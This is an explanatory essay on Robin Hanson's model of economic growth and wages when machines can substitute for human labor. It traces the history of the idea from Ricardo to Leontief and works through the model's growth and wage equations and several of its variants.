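# Robin Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence": a model of growth and wages when machines can do human work

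## Machines and wages in economics before the model, 1821 to 1998

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is a short theoretical paper about an economy in which machines can do the jobs people do now. Hanson, an American economist, takes a standard model of economic growth and adds machines that count as workers and that firms can build like other equipment. In the main example, world output grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, while wages fall as fast as the price of computers. People can still grow rich, but mostly by owning capital rather than by working.

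Machines have, on the whole, raised wages for two centuries, yet Hanson's model predicts falling wages. Hanson reconciles the two by distinguishing between machines' effects as complements and as substitutes. A machine complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. Carriages made horses more useful, for example, and then cars replaced them. Hanson takes the comparison with horses from computer and robotics researchers, and cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson thought the end of most human toil would be good news, since most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs.

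The history of horses supports the comparison fairly well. A horse can pull about fifty times as much weight in a canal boat as in a cart, so when England dug its canals, some observers expected the country to need far fewer horses. But trade grew, and demand for horses held steady or rose, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, and the number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. After the internal combustion engine arrived,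 the number of horses fell to three million by 1960.

Some economists doubt that this could happen to people, because of comparative advantage: even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything is less bad at some things, and total output rises if the worker does those. Comparative advantage guarantees that the weaker worker can do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay. The horse essay uses an example to show why it did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in plowing, and each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer gets rid of the horse.

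### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, largely to retract an opinion. He had believed that labor-saving machines benefit everyone, including workers, because the capital that had employed the displaced workers would employ them again in another trade. He now thought this was wrong, and gave an example.

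A capitalist has £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays workers for the year. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. The next year, the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine and leaves the other half at their usual work. By the end of that year, they have produced a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. The capitalist takes the same £2,000 profit and is as wealthy as before, but only £5,500 remains to pay workers, down from £13,000, because the machine can't be paid out as wages.

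Ricardo distinguished a country's net produce, which landlords and capitalists receive, from its gross produce, which also includes what workers live on. A machine is worth installing whenever it raises the net produce, even if the gross produce falls, as it does here from £15,000 to £7,500. He applied the same reasoning to horses. If a farmer who employs a hundred men can earn more by giving the food of fifty men to horses, the farmer will do it, and the fifty will lose their living unless the extra income is large enough to employ them too.

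Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of draining the fund that pays existing workers. He also argued that higher profits lead to more saving and in time to more hiring, and that if a country refused machines, its capital would go abroad and employ none of its workers.

Later economists disputed whether the example could hold in a competitive market. Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist, argued that an invention worth adopting could not reduce total output. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, used an example with robots to show that, contrary to Wicksell, machinery can lower both wages and total output. The proof that output can fall keeps Ricardo's assumption that the number of workers adjusts until the wage just covers subsistence. When a machine reduces the demand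 for labor, population shrinks and total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise, so output falls.

### Two forecasts of replacement, and the standard reply

Hanson names John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief as famous economists who forecast that machines would eventually substitute for most human labor. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes expected that within a lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when economies save labor faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment." He thought that in a century people in progressive countries would be four to eight times richer and might work fifteen hours a week. He forecast shorter hours but did not predict that wages would collapse.

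Leontief's forecast is much closer to Hanson's. In September 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, he published *The Distribution of Work and Income* in Scientific American. He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, and that human labor might not remain the principal factor of production. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay at length, including its description of Adam and Eve back in a Paradise where goods arrive without work. Nobody there earns a wage, so without new income policies "everyone would starve in Paradise." In a short article the next year, Leontief also discussed horses. Farmers could not keep their horses by feeding them fewer oats, so they got rid of them, and because horses don't vote, this caused no political trouble.

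Leontief also described people who had come through such a change comfortably. A prosperous Iowa farm family of the 1930s worked 75 or 80 hours a week, and its income was essentially wages. Fifty years later the family's wage income was probably no higher and perhaps lower, but the return on its machinery more than made up the difference. Owners of capital in Hanson's model are in the same position. Conversable Economist objects that most of the family's neighbors had left farming by then, since farming's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those fifty years. The unemployment forecast also failed, as the American rate fell back to 5.5% or below several times in the following decades, although inequality did rise.

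For the standard view, that machines would go on complementing labor, Hanson cites a 1977 book by Herbert Simon, an economist who was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon had little patience with the opposite view. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb. He also had an argument, in a 1965 book that economists largely forgot. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets it out. Suppose one unit of output requires *a* hours of labor at wage *w* and *b* units of capital at interest rate *r*, and sells for a price of 1. Competition makes cost equal price:

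w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a unit of output takes half an hour of labor and half a unit of capital, with interest at 10%. Capital then costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for half an hour of work, a wage of 0.90 an hour. If a new technique cuts the labor needed to 0.4 hours, the same 0.45 pays for less time and the wage rises to about 1.13. If the technique instead cuts the capital needed to 0.4 units, capital costs 0.44 and the wage rises to 1.12. Workers gain in both cases. Simon allowed one exception, a technique that needs so much capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rates rise sharply. Digitopoly notes that the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning reached a more general version of the result in 2019 without knowing of Simon's.

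The argument is sound, but only when labor is the sole input in fixed supply. Savers can always provide more capital at the going interest rate, so all the gains from better technology go to wages. Once firms can manufacture workers, labor is no longer in fixed supply, and the gains can go to interest or to the owners of whatever else is scarce.

### How a production function sets a wage

If 100 workers in an economy produce 10,000 units of output a year and one more worker would add 25 units, the marginal product of labor is 25. Employers competing for workers will bid the wage up to 25, because at 24 an employer gains by offering a little more. They will not pay 26, because the last worker hired would then cost more than they add. Since the workers are interchangeable, they all earn 25.

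Hanson calculates marginal products from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labor, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The powers α, β and γ are the product shares, which measure each input's weight. If α is 0.25, 1% more labor yields about 0.25% more output. The marginal product of labor is α × Y / L, which in the imaginary economy is 0.25 × 10,000 / 100, or 25 units. Total wages are 2,500 units, a quarter of output.

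If β is 0.5, doubling the capital raises output to about 14,140 and the wage to about 35, since each worker has more to work with. This is complementarity, and it is how machines have mostly affected wages so far. Doubling the workers instead, with the original capital, raises output only to about 11,890 and lowers the wage to about 15. The result is the same whether the second hundred workers are people or machines that do the same jobs.

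Doubling the labor raised output by only 19% because each added worker had less capital to share, which economists call diminishing returns to a single input. Hanson makes a stronger assumption, diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling labor, capital and computers still yields less than twice the output. In the formula, α, β and γ therefore add up to less than 1. In his main example they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, which add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs multiplies output by about 1.7. He assumes this so that the economy can settle into growth at a constant percentage rate. Without the assumption, growth in the model could speed up without limit.

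### Malthus, and workers that come from factories

The example held the number of workers fixed and then doubled it by assumption. In 1798 the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued that population responds to income. When food production rises, people are better off for a while, but then they have more surviving children, and the larger population brings income per head back down to where it was. In an economy like this, called Malthusian, technology may improve for centuries and the result is more people living about as poorly as before.

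Keynes estimated that the standard of life in the civilized centers of the world never rose by more than about 100% between 2000 BC and AD 1700, and that it had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States, despite enormous population growth. He blamed the long stagnation on a lack of inventions and accumulated capital, and did not mention births. Output per head rises whenever output grows faster than population, as it has for the past two or three centuries.

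Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, doubted that humanity had escaped Malthusian poverty for good. The escape had lasted only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and if people inherit a wish for large families from their parents, those who have it should eventually make up most of the population. But Hanson expected the economy soon to grow faster than the human population possibly could. Wealth per head would then have to rise, at least until someone invented artificial wombs, or until raw materials and new knowledge began to run out.

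That protection disappears if firms can manufacture workers. The essay deals with uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model of it on a computer, without needing to understand how the brain thinks. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave as the original person did and could do the same work. It could also be copied, and the copies would need no childhood or schooling. If somebody paid for it, the number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them.

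Hanson gives the example of an upload who practices contract law. A lender offers to finance a copy of her, which will repay the loan out of its fees. She agrees if she expects the copy's remaining income to give it a life worth living, and the copy decides the same way when it gets such an offer. Copying continues until contract lawyers' fees fall close to the lowest income that any such upload will accept. Even if most uploads refuse on principle, the result changes little, because a few who agree are enough to fill the profession. There are then more contract lawyers than ever, many of them copies of one person, while many of the original lawyers have lost their work.

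Wages fall toward subsistence in both Ricardo's argument and Hanson's 1994 argument, but in Ricardo's the demand for labor falls and the human population shrinks to match. In Hanson's, total output and the number of workers both rise, and wages fall because the number of workers grows faster than output. People who are not uploads lose their wages but can still end up better off if they own diverse assets, including a claim on what uploads earn. Hanson advised readers to diversify or, failing that, to save more.

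### From the essay to the working paper

In the 1994 essay, published in *Extropy*, a magazine about future technology, Hanson predicted that wages would fall and that population and total wealth would rise, but he did not say how fast. A footnote contained an early form of a model, with output treated as a product of powers of labor and other capital. On 30 September 1998 Hanson, by then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, announced the first draft of a formal treatment, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), on the Extropians mailing list. The draft covered any machine that could take a worker's place, whether an upload or an artificial intelligence written from scratch. In the abstract, Hanson stated his two main results, that growth would be faster by a factor of ten or more and that wages would fall as fast as computer prices.

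Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was among the first to reply on the list. He did not dispute the economics but objected that the picture was too calm. He wrote that such fast growth would wreck national economies and probably end in wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind. Hanson's model did not include governments or armies, and he did not add them.

The later version, Hanson (2001), *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, circulated as a working paper. The 1998 abstract described machines that substitute for human labor "rather than complement" it. In the 2001 abstract, machines both complement and substitute for human labor. They raise wages while they do only a few jobs, and can lower wages once they do most jobs.

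## The basic model: faster growth and falling wages

Hanson starts from the Solow-Swan model, the standard textbook account of growth. In it, labor and capital produce output, and people save part of the output to make more capital. He changes it in two places. He separates computers from other capital, because computer prices have long fallen much faster than other prices, and he lets some machines count as labor. The production equation keeps its form:

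Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

K is again ordinary capital and M ordinary computers, but labor now has two parts:

L = H + U

H is human labor, and U is labor by machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. Because the equation adds them, one unit of machine labor can replace one unit of human labor. Ordinary computers enter the equation separately, so more of them make every worker, human or machine, more productive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also treats machines as perfect substitutes for human labor, and wages in its model also fall as the machines accumulate.

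The spending equation shows where output goes:

Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

C is the amount people consume. A prime marks the amount added to a stock each year. P is the price of one unit of computer capital, measured in ordinary output. If P is 3, one more machine worker costs three units of consumption or three units of new factories. Ordinary computers and machine workers have the same P, so their prices fall together. Software can go under M or K, depending on whether its price falls like that of hardware. H does not appear because the human population grows at its own fixed rate and can't be increased by spending.

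Hanson also assumes that nothing wears out, that firms can build any kind of capital instantly, and that technology improves at rates set outside the model, with A rising and P falling. He assumes too that the interest rate, I, stays constant as long as output grows at a constant rate. This holds if, for example, savers have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The interest rate then equals savers' impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption, since people who expect to be much richer soon will save only for a high return. Hanson gives no figure for impatience, but if it is 5% a year, the interest rate is about 9% when the economy grows by 4.3% a year and about 50% when it grows by 45%.

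### What a computer costs to use for a year

Suppose an investor borrows P to buy a computer, uses it for a short time t, and sells it. The computer earns its marginal product, Y_M, for that time. Its price changes at the rate g_P, which is negative, so it sells for P × (1 + g_P × t). The investor owes P × (1 + I × t). Competition among investors removes any profit or loss, so

Y_M × t + P × (1 + g_P × t) = P × (1 + I × t)

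which simplifies to

Y_M = (I − g_P) × P

The right-hand side is the yearly cost of using a computer. For ordinary capital, whose price stays at 1, the same reasoning gives a yearly cost of I.

If computer prices halve every two years, g_P is −34.7% a year. With interest at 5%, a $1,000 computer costs its owner $50 a year in interest and $347 a year in lost value, at the rate it is losing value on the day of purchase. A $1,000 machine with a steady price would cost only the $50. So the faster computer prices fall, the more a computer has to earn now to justify buying it before the price drops.

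Economists call this the user cost of capital. Wilson, in *User Cost*, explains it with a leased car, whose rent has to cover wear, taxes, the car's loss of market value and the interest its owner could have earned by selling it. Hanson's version leaves out wear and taxes. The loss of value matters most for computers. Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, calls the cost of capital an essential concept for the economics of information technology because the technology's prices fall so fast.

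### When machine workers become worth building

At first P is so high that a machine worker would cost more per year than a person earns. Nobody builds one, so U is zero and all labor is human. The wage is labor's marginal product:

wage = α × Y / H

Wages therefore rise in step with output per person. In Hanson's main example, output grows by 4.3% a year and population by 1.5%, so wages grow by 2.8% and double about every 25 years. The cost of a machine worker falls by 34.7% a year. If a machine worker initially costs a thousand times the human wage, it becomes competitive in about 18 years.

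No new invention is needed at that moment. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, observe that machines could be perfect substitutes for workers all along but cost too much. In the 2025 revision, they credit Hanson with the further point that if a machine that can do all work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable, even if it never gets cheaper.

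Once investors build machine workers, they have to earn the same return on them as on ordinary computers, or they would buy only the better investment. A machine worker earns the going wage, so

wage = (I − g_P) × P

No employer will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine that does the same work equally well. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 in the fast phase, when interest is about 50%. Interest is $50,000 a year and the machine loses about $35,000 in value, so using it costs about $85,000 a year, and a person doing the same job earns the same amount. Two years later, a new machine costs $50,000 and the wage is about $42,000. After ten years, the wage is about $2,600.

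That may be less than a person needs to live on, because machines can keep working for less if they cost less to maintain. Hanson adds that whoever pays for a new machine must be repaid from its wages. The wage is the same whether an investor owns the machine or the machine is autonomous and pays off a debt, like the copied lawyer in the 1994 essay.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar rule in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that model converge to the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce what the worker does.

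### The growth formula

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its share:

g_Y = g_A + α × g_L + β × g_K + γ × g_M

The cost rules determine how fast the inputs grow. The marginal product of ordinary capital, β × Y / K, must equal the constant interest rate, so K grows as fast as Y. The marginal product of computers, γ × Y / M, must fall as fast as P, so M grows faster than output, at g_Y − g_P. Before the switch to machine workers, labor grows only as fast as the human population, at g_H. After the switch, labor's marginal product must also fall as fast as P, so labor grows at g_Y − g_P too.

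Putting these rates into the equation and solving for g_Y gives one formula for both phases:

g_Y = (g_A + α̃ × g_H − γ̃ × g_P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before the switch, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. Afterwards, α̃ = 0 and γ̃ = α + γ, so labor's whole share moves from the slow-growing human population to computers, which keep getting cheaper.

In Hanson's main example, with α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years.

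| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Human population | 0.38% | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | 0.69% | 9.36% |
| Numerator | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Denominator | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |

Output doubles every 16 years before the switch and about every 18 months after it. The 45% growth rate after the switch is continuous, so output grows by about 57% over a year.

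The numerator becomes five times as large because falling computer prices now apply to 27% of production instead of 2%. With the old denominator, that would raise growth to about 22% a year. The smaller denominator, which reflects how much growth leads to further growth, slightly more than doubles that rate. Before the switch, when technology raises output by 1%, people can afford 1% more capital and computers, which raise output by another 0.52%. That extra output pays for still more capital and computers, and the total increase comes to about 2.1%. With machine workers, people can also buy more labor, so each 1% leads to another 0.77% and the total is about 4.3%.

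Hanson ignores wear and construction delays, but neither would change these growth rates much. If machines wore out by a fixed percentage each year, their yearly cost and the wage would both be higher by that percentage of the machine price, but would still fall as fast as P. A fixed delay in building machines would also change the level of output more than its steady growth rate.

### Which assumptions produce the 45%

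Falling computer prices make up nine-tenths of the numerator in the fast phase. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 2.9% a year before the switch and 4.3% after it. Wages would then stay flat instead of falling, since neither the interest rate nor P would change. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern in a simplified version of Hanson's model, where wages fall toward zero if technology makes both robots and other equipment more effective, but stagnate if it improves only the other equipment.

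Computer prices came close to halving every two years in the late 1990s, but they fell more slowly over the longer record. Jorgenson found that American computer prices fell by 17.1% a year from 1959 to 1995 and by 32.1% a year from 1995 to 1999. Relative to other prices, which were rising, the declines were about 21% and 34%. If the relative price of computers fell by 21% a year, growth with machine workers would be about 29% a year. That is still a drastic change, but output would take nearly two and a half years to double.

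The result is even more sensitive to diminishing returns. In one variant, Hanson raises all three product shares by 20%, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.024, and lowers the growth of general technology so that the economy before the switch still grows as it does now. Output then doubles in less than six months. The shares add up to 0.924 instead of 0.77, so the denominator falls from 0.23 to 0.076 and growth reaches about 150% a year. The 45% growth in the main example happens to be near the rate at which computers improve, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarizes the result as growth near that rate. This variant shows that the two rates need not match in the model.

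Hanson chose strong diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. If the missing 0.23 represents the share of land and other natural resources, which nobody can manufacture, his main example is cautious, because Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5%. With a denominator of 0.05, each 1% improvement in technology would raise output by 20%.

Without diminishing returns, growth can be fast even if computers never get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where doubling labor and capital doubles output, technology does not improve and hardware prices are constant. They estimate that enough computing to match one human brain costs about $15,000, assuming that software can use it as efficiently as the brain does. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of output, as Western countries often have. All the growth comes from reinvestment, because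 the output of machine workers helps pay for more of them.

### More machines, lower wages, richer owners

With machine workers, labor grows at g_Y − g_P, or 45% plus 35%, about 80% a year. Nearly all the new workers are machines. Over ten years of steady growth in the fast phase, output rises about 90-fold and the number of workers about 2,900-fold, so output per worker and wages both fall to 1/32 of their starting levels. This is the Malthusian part of the model, with machines as the growing population.

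Wages still make up a quarter of output, but almost all of them go to machines, or to whoever owns or lends to them. Even though the human population grows by about 16% over the same ten years, people's combined wages fall to less than 4% of what they were, while the economy grows to 90 times its original size.

Hanson says these results "may be consistent with" rapidly rising human income if people keep a constant fraction of capital, because their income from capital then grows with the economy. After ten years, that income is about 90 times as large, or 78 times as large per person, which makes the lost wages unimportant on average. The capital can include machine workers, owned directly or financed through loans. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, Hanson writes that people who own real estate or businesses that build, maintain or supply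 machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small part of this wealth should let people live comfortably.

To keep a constant fraction of the world's capital, an owner has to reinvest most of the return. Suppose someone earns $85,000 in wages and owns $100,000 of capital, with interest at 50%. The capital returns $50,000 in a year, but to keep up with an economy growing by 45%, the owner has to reinvest about $45,000 and can spend only $5,000. After ten years the wage has fallen to $2,600, but the capital has grown to about $9 million, and the owner can spend about $450,000 a year while keeping the same share. An owner who instead spends the whole return every year still gets $50,000 a year, but after ten years their share of the world's capital is only a ninetieth of what it was. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, landowners keep their share without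 saving anything, because the quantity of land is fixed and its rent rises as fast as output.

Someone who owns no capital has only the falling wage. Average income can rise enormously while this happens. The model does not separate rich and poor households, and nothing in it gives everyone some capital or stops a few people from ending up with most of it. A good outcome for humans therefore depends on an assumption about ownership that Hanson does not derive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes giving a small part of the growing output to workers whose labor has lost its value. In an economy that grows 90-fold in a decade, a small part would be a lot of money, but someone would have to decide to transfer it.

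### The gap between the two phases

Hanson compares steady growth with and without machine workers but does not calculate the transition between them, and his growth formula gives no rate for that period. With 5% impatience, his equations imply that ordinary capital has to fall relative to output, from more than five years' worth to about one, while investment rises from about 25% of output to about 70%. Savers would presumably put their money into machine workers for a while, because the economy would already have more factories and roads than its few workers could use well.

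Wages might not start falling at once either. The wage equals (I − g_P) × P, and as the interest rate rises from 9% to 50%, the term in brackets rises from 0.44 to 0.85. That nearly doubles the wage at a given computer price, enough to offset about two years of falling prices. Hanson allows for this, writing that wages fall with computer prices unless interest rates rise very rapidly. The interest rate can't keep rising once growth is steady, so this effect is temporary.

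Hanson expected readers to find 45% growth hard to believe, and answered that his own projection from historical growth put a comparable speed-up around 2025. A separate problem is that machines in the basic model become competitive at every human job at the same moment, which is not how automation has worked so far.

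## Human-only jobs, learning by doing and gradual automation

Hanson then relaxes several assumptions of the basic model to see which results still hold. Output grows much faster with machine workers in every version, but wages depend more on the details. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, wrote that changing work hours, endogenous technology, gradual automation and a separate treatment of software do not alter the essential conclusions. Sandberg did not mention jobs that only people can do, which reverse the result on wages.

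The change to work hours matters least. In the basic model, people work a fixed share of their time. Hanson instead lets them choose how much to work, and assumes that they value consumption, leisure and work itself. If the three count equally, people who own nothing work two-thirds of the time, because work brings them both income and fulfillment. People who live on capital, with wages too small to matter, work half the time, only because they like it. Hours therefore fall during the switch to machine workers and then settle at a new level, so the steady growth rates stay the same.

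### Jobs that only people can do

Some customers may insist on human service. Hanson suggests that there may be status in being served by a real person instead of a machine imitation. Suppose people keep spending a constant fraction of their income on such services, so that human labor's product share falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Computers and machine workers then have a share of 0.22 instead of 0.27, and the growth formula gives

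g_Y = (1% + 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.22 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 8.7% / 0.28 = 31%

Output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which is still about seven times as fast as before the switch. Wages change much more. They grow by almost 30% a year, instead of falling by 35% as in the basic model, because the wage is now 0.05 × Y / H and so grows as fast as output per person. Human workers can't be manufactured, so their labor is scarce again, and each added machine makes the remaining human work more valuable.

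Workers could still have some bad years. If their share of income falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the wage at any given level of output drops to a fifth of what it was, and wages take about five and a half years to recover at the new growth rate. Everyone also has to find a human-only job, which is easy in the model because all workers are interchangeable.

If the human share shrank by 10% a year, wages would still rise by roughly 20% a year, and they would fall only if the share shrank by about 30% a year or more. So the prediction of falling wages depends on what rich people will want to buy. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as work in which customers may still prefer people. They also point out that total spending on horses has not approached zero since motor vehicles replaced them in most tasks. They think we can't use economic theory to predict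 what such old-fashioned services will be worth.

### Technology that improves with use

In the basic model, technology improves at the same rate however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tries a version with endogenous technology, in which people learn by doing. General technology, A, is proportional to all the output so far raised to a power φ. The price of computers falls with the total use of computers so far, raised to a power ψ. When something grows at a steady rate, its accumulated total grows at the same rate, so

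g_A = φ × g_Y

g_P = −ψ × g_M

The paper prints the second equation with g_Y in place of g_M, which must be a slip. Computer prices fall eight times as fast as output grows, so ψ would have to be about 8, and Hanson assumes that it is below 1. The version with g_M leads to the paper's final formula. Computers grow at g_Y − g_P, so g_P equals −g_Y × ψ / (1 − ψ), and substituting this into the growth formula gives

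g_Y = α̃ × g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃ / (1 − ψ))

Human population is the only term left in the numerator, because economic growth now drives everything else. Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which reproduces the 4.3% growth and the halving of computer prices every two years. He then moves a very small part of production from people to machines.

| Human labor's share, α̃ | Computers' share, γ̃ | Denominator | Growth of output | Doubling time |
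|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.088 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 57% | 15 months |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.003 | no steady rate | none |

The paper gives a doubling time of 13 months for the middle case. The rounded values of φ and ψ give nearly 15 months, because the result is very sensitive to small rounding errors. With exogenous technology, the same change would only cut the doubling time from 16 years to 14.

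The denominator explains the difference. With ψ at 0.89, 1 / (1 − ψ) is about 9, so each percentage point of production that moves to computers lowers the denominator by nine points. This effect is large because cheaper computers lead people to use more of them, and the added experience makes computers cheaper again. The denominator starts at 8.8 points, so it reaches zero once about one percentage point of production, or 4% of human labor's original share, has moved to computers. At zero, each 1% of extra output leads to enough investment and learning to produce another 1%. Growth then keeps accelerating, and the formula no longer applies.

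Hanson's model matches past growth, but that match can't show whether experience caused the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that when production grows along a smooth exponential path, accumulated production does too, so the effect of experience is hard to distinguish from the effect of time. The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered military goods for reasons that had little to do with their cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that experience and technical progress unrelated to experience lowered wartime costs by roughly similar amounts.

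If experience accounts for only half of the past improvement in both computers and general technology, lowering human labor's share to 0.241 cuts the doubling time only to 13 years, and steady growth remains possible until the share falls to about 0.06. The extreme sensitivity disappears, but a complete switch to machine workers still makes growth accelerate without limit. Hanson returns to exogenous technology for the rest of the paper to keep the estimates conservative.

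### Machines that take over one job at a time

Hanson next removes the assumption that machines become competitive at every human job at once. He arranges all jobs on a line from 0 to 1, in order of how much better people are at them than machines. The human advantage at job θ, written a(θ), is the number of machines that it takes to do one person's work there. If h(θ) people and m(θ) machines work at a job, its output is

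f(θ) = a(θ) × h(θ) + m(θ)

and total output follows from

ln Y = ln A + β × ln K + ρ × (the average of ln f(θ) over all jobs)

Here ρ is the combined product share of people and computers, 0.27 in the main example. People and machines are substitutes within a job but complements across jobs, because doing one job better raises the value of doing the others well. Computers do more of the jobs as they get cheaper, and this model has no separate category for machine intelligence.

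A person earns the same wage in every job, and a machine costs the same to use in every job. Suppose the wage is four times the yearly cost of a machine. Employers will then hire people wherever one person does the work of more than four machines, and use machines everywhere else. Because the jobs are in order of human advantage, machines do all the jobs below some border job b, and people do all the jobs above it. At the border the two cost the same:

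wage = a(b) × (I − g_P) × P

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares jobs to a landscape with a rising ocean. Machines do the tasks under water, the border job is the shore, and tasks such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground.

The wage also equals the marginal product of human labor, as in the basic model. People do a fraction 1 − b of the jobs, so

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × Y / H

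This explains how wages can rise through a long period of automation and then fall. When machines go from doing 10% of jobs to 20%, the human share falls from 90% to 80%, and output per person has to rise by only 12.5% to keep wages level. When machines go from 80% to 90%, the human share falls from 20% to 10%, and output per person has to double.

In Hanson's example of a fast transition, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th, and machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. The advantage at the border triples while the price of computers halves twice, so the wage ends at 3 × 1/4, or 3/4, of its starting level, a fall of 25%. The share of jobs done by humans falls to a third of its starting level. For both wage equations to hold in a transition this fast, output per person must rise to 3/4 ÷ 1/3, or 9/4, of its starting level, which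 is growth of 22% a year.

The 25% fall assumes a constant interest rate. If it rose from 9% to 25% over the four years, wages would end about where they began, but output per person would have to triple for machines to make the same progress.

The speed of automation also depends on how the human advantage varies across jobs. If people had the same advantage in all the jobs between the 25th and 75th percentiles, machines could take them over in two years with the same 22% growth, and wages would halve. The IEEE Spectrum article describes this case as a wide plateau just above the water. Hanson expects such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are copies of human brains, because their relative abilities at most tasks should be close to people's.

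### Whether wages must fall in the end

If people's advantage over machines is limited, wages eventually fall with computer prices. For example, if a person can never do the work of more than ten machines at any job, the wage can't exceed ten times the cost of using a machine, however much the economy grows.

Without a limit, wages can keep rising, because the border moves into jobs where people have a growing advantage over machines. Wages rise if the advantage at the border grows faster than the price of computers falls. Suppose the advantage doubles each time the fraction of jobs that people do halves. Once output is growing by about 45% a year, that fraction shrinks by 39% a year and wages rise by about 4% a year. If the advantage instead grows by 41% with each halving, wages fall by about 9% a year. In both cases, total wages become a negligible part of output, and machines eventually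 take over any given job.

So gradual automation alone does not guarantee falling wages. Hanson says this when he derives the result, but in the abstract he says without qualification that the results are robust to incremental automation. They are robust if the human advantage has a limit or rises slowly enough over the last few jobs. He does not show whether either condition holds.

### How fast output grows during the change

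The production equation also gives a growth rate for the transition, which the basic model lacks. Let α = ρ × (1 − b) be the share of the jobs that people do, and γ = ρ × b the share of the jobs that machines do. The growth rate of output is then

g_Y = g_A + β × g_K + γ × (growth of machines per job) + α × (growth of people per job)

With a constant interest rate, ordinary capital grows at g_Y and machines per job at g_Y − g_P. People per job grow at g_H − g_α, because the same people crowd into fewer jobs as α shrinks. The movement of the border has no further effect, since people and machines produce the same amount at the border job when they cost the same. Substituting these rates gives

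(1 − β − γ) × g_Y = g_A + α × g_H − γ × g_P − α × g_α

The equation in the paper has one more term on the right, −(α + γ) × g_a, where g_a is the growth rate of the human advantage at the border. This term does not follow from the production equation, because the advantage at each job stays the same. The advantage at the border rises only because the border moves to a different job.

The four-year example confirms the correction. Halfway through, when machines do half the jobs and take over another 12.5% of them each year, the main example's numbers give growth of about 25% a year, enough for the 22% growth per person that the four-year example requires. About nine points of the 25% come from the last term, which measures the gain from concentrating people in fewer jobs. With the extra term as printed, growth at the same moment would be only about 5% a year, which is too slow.

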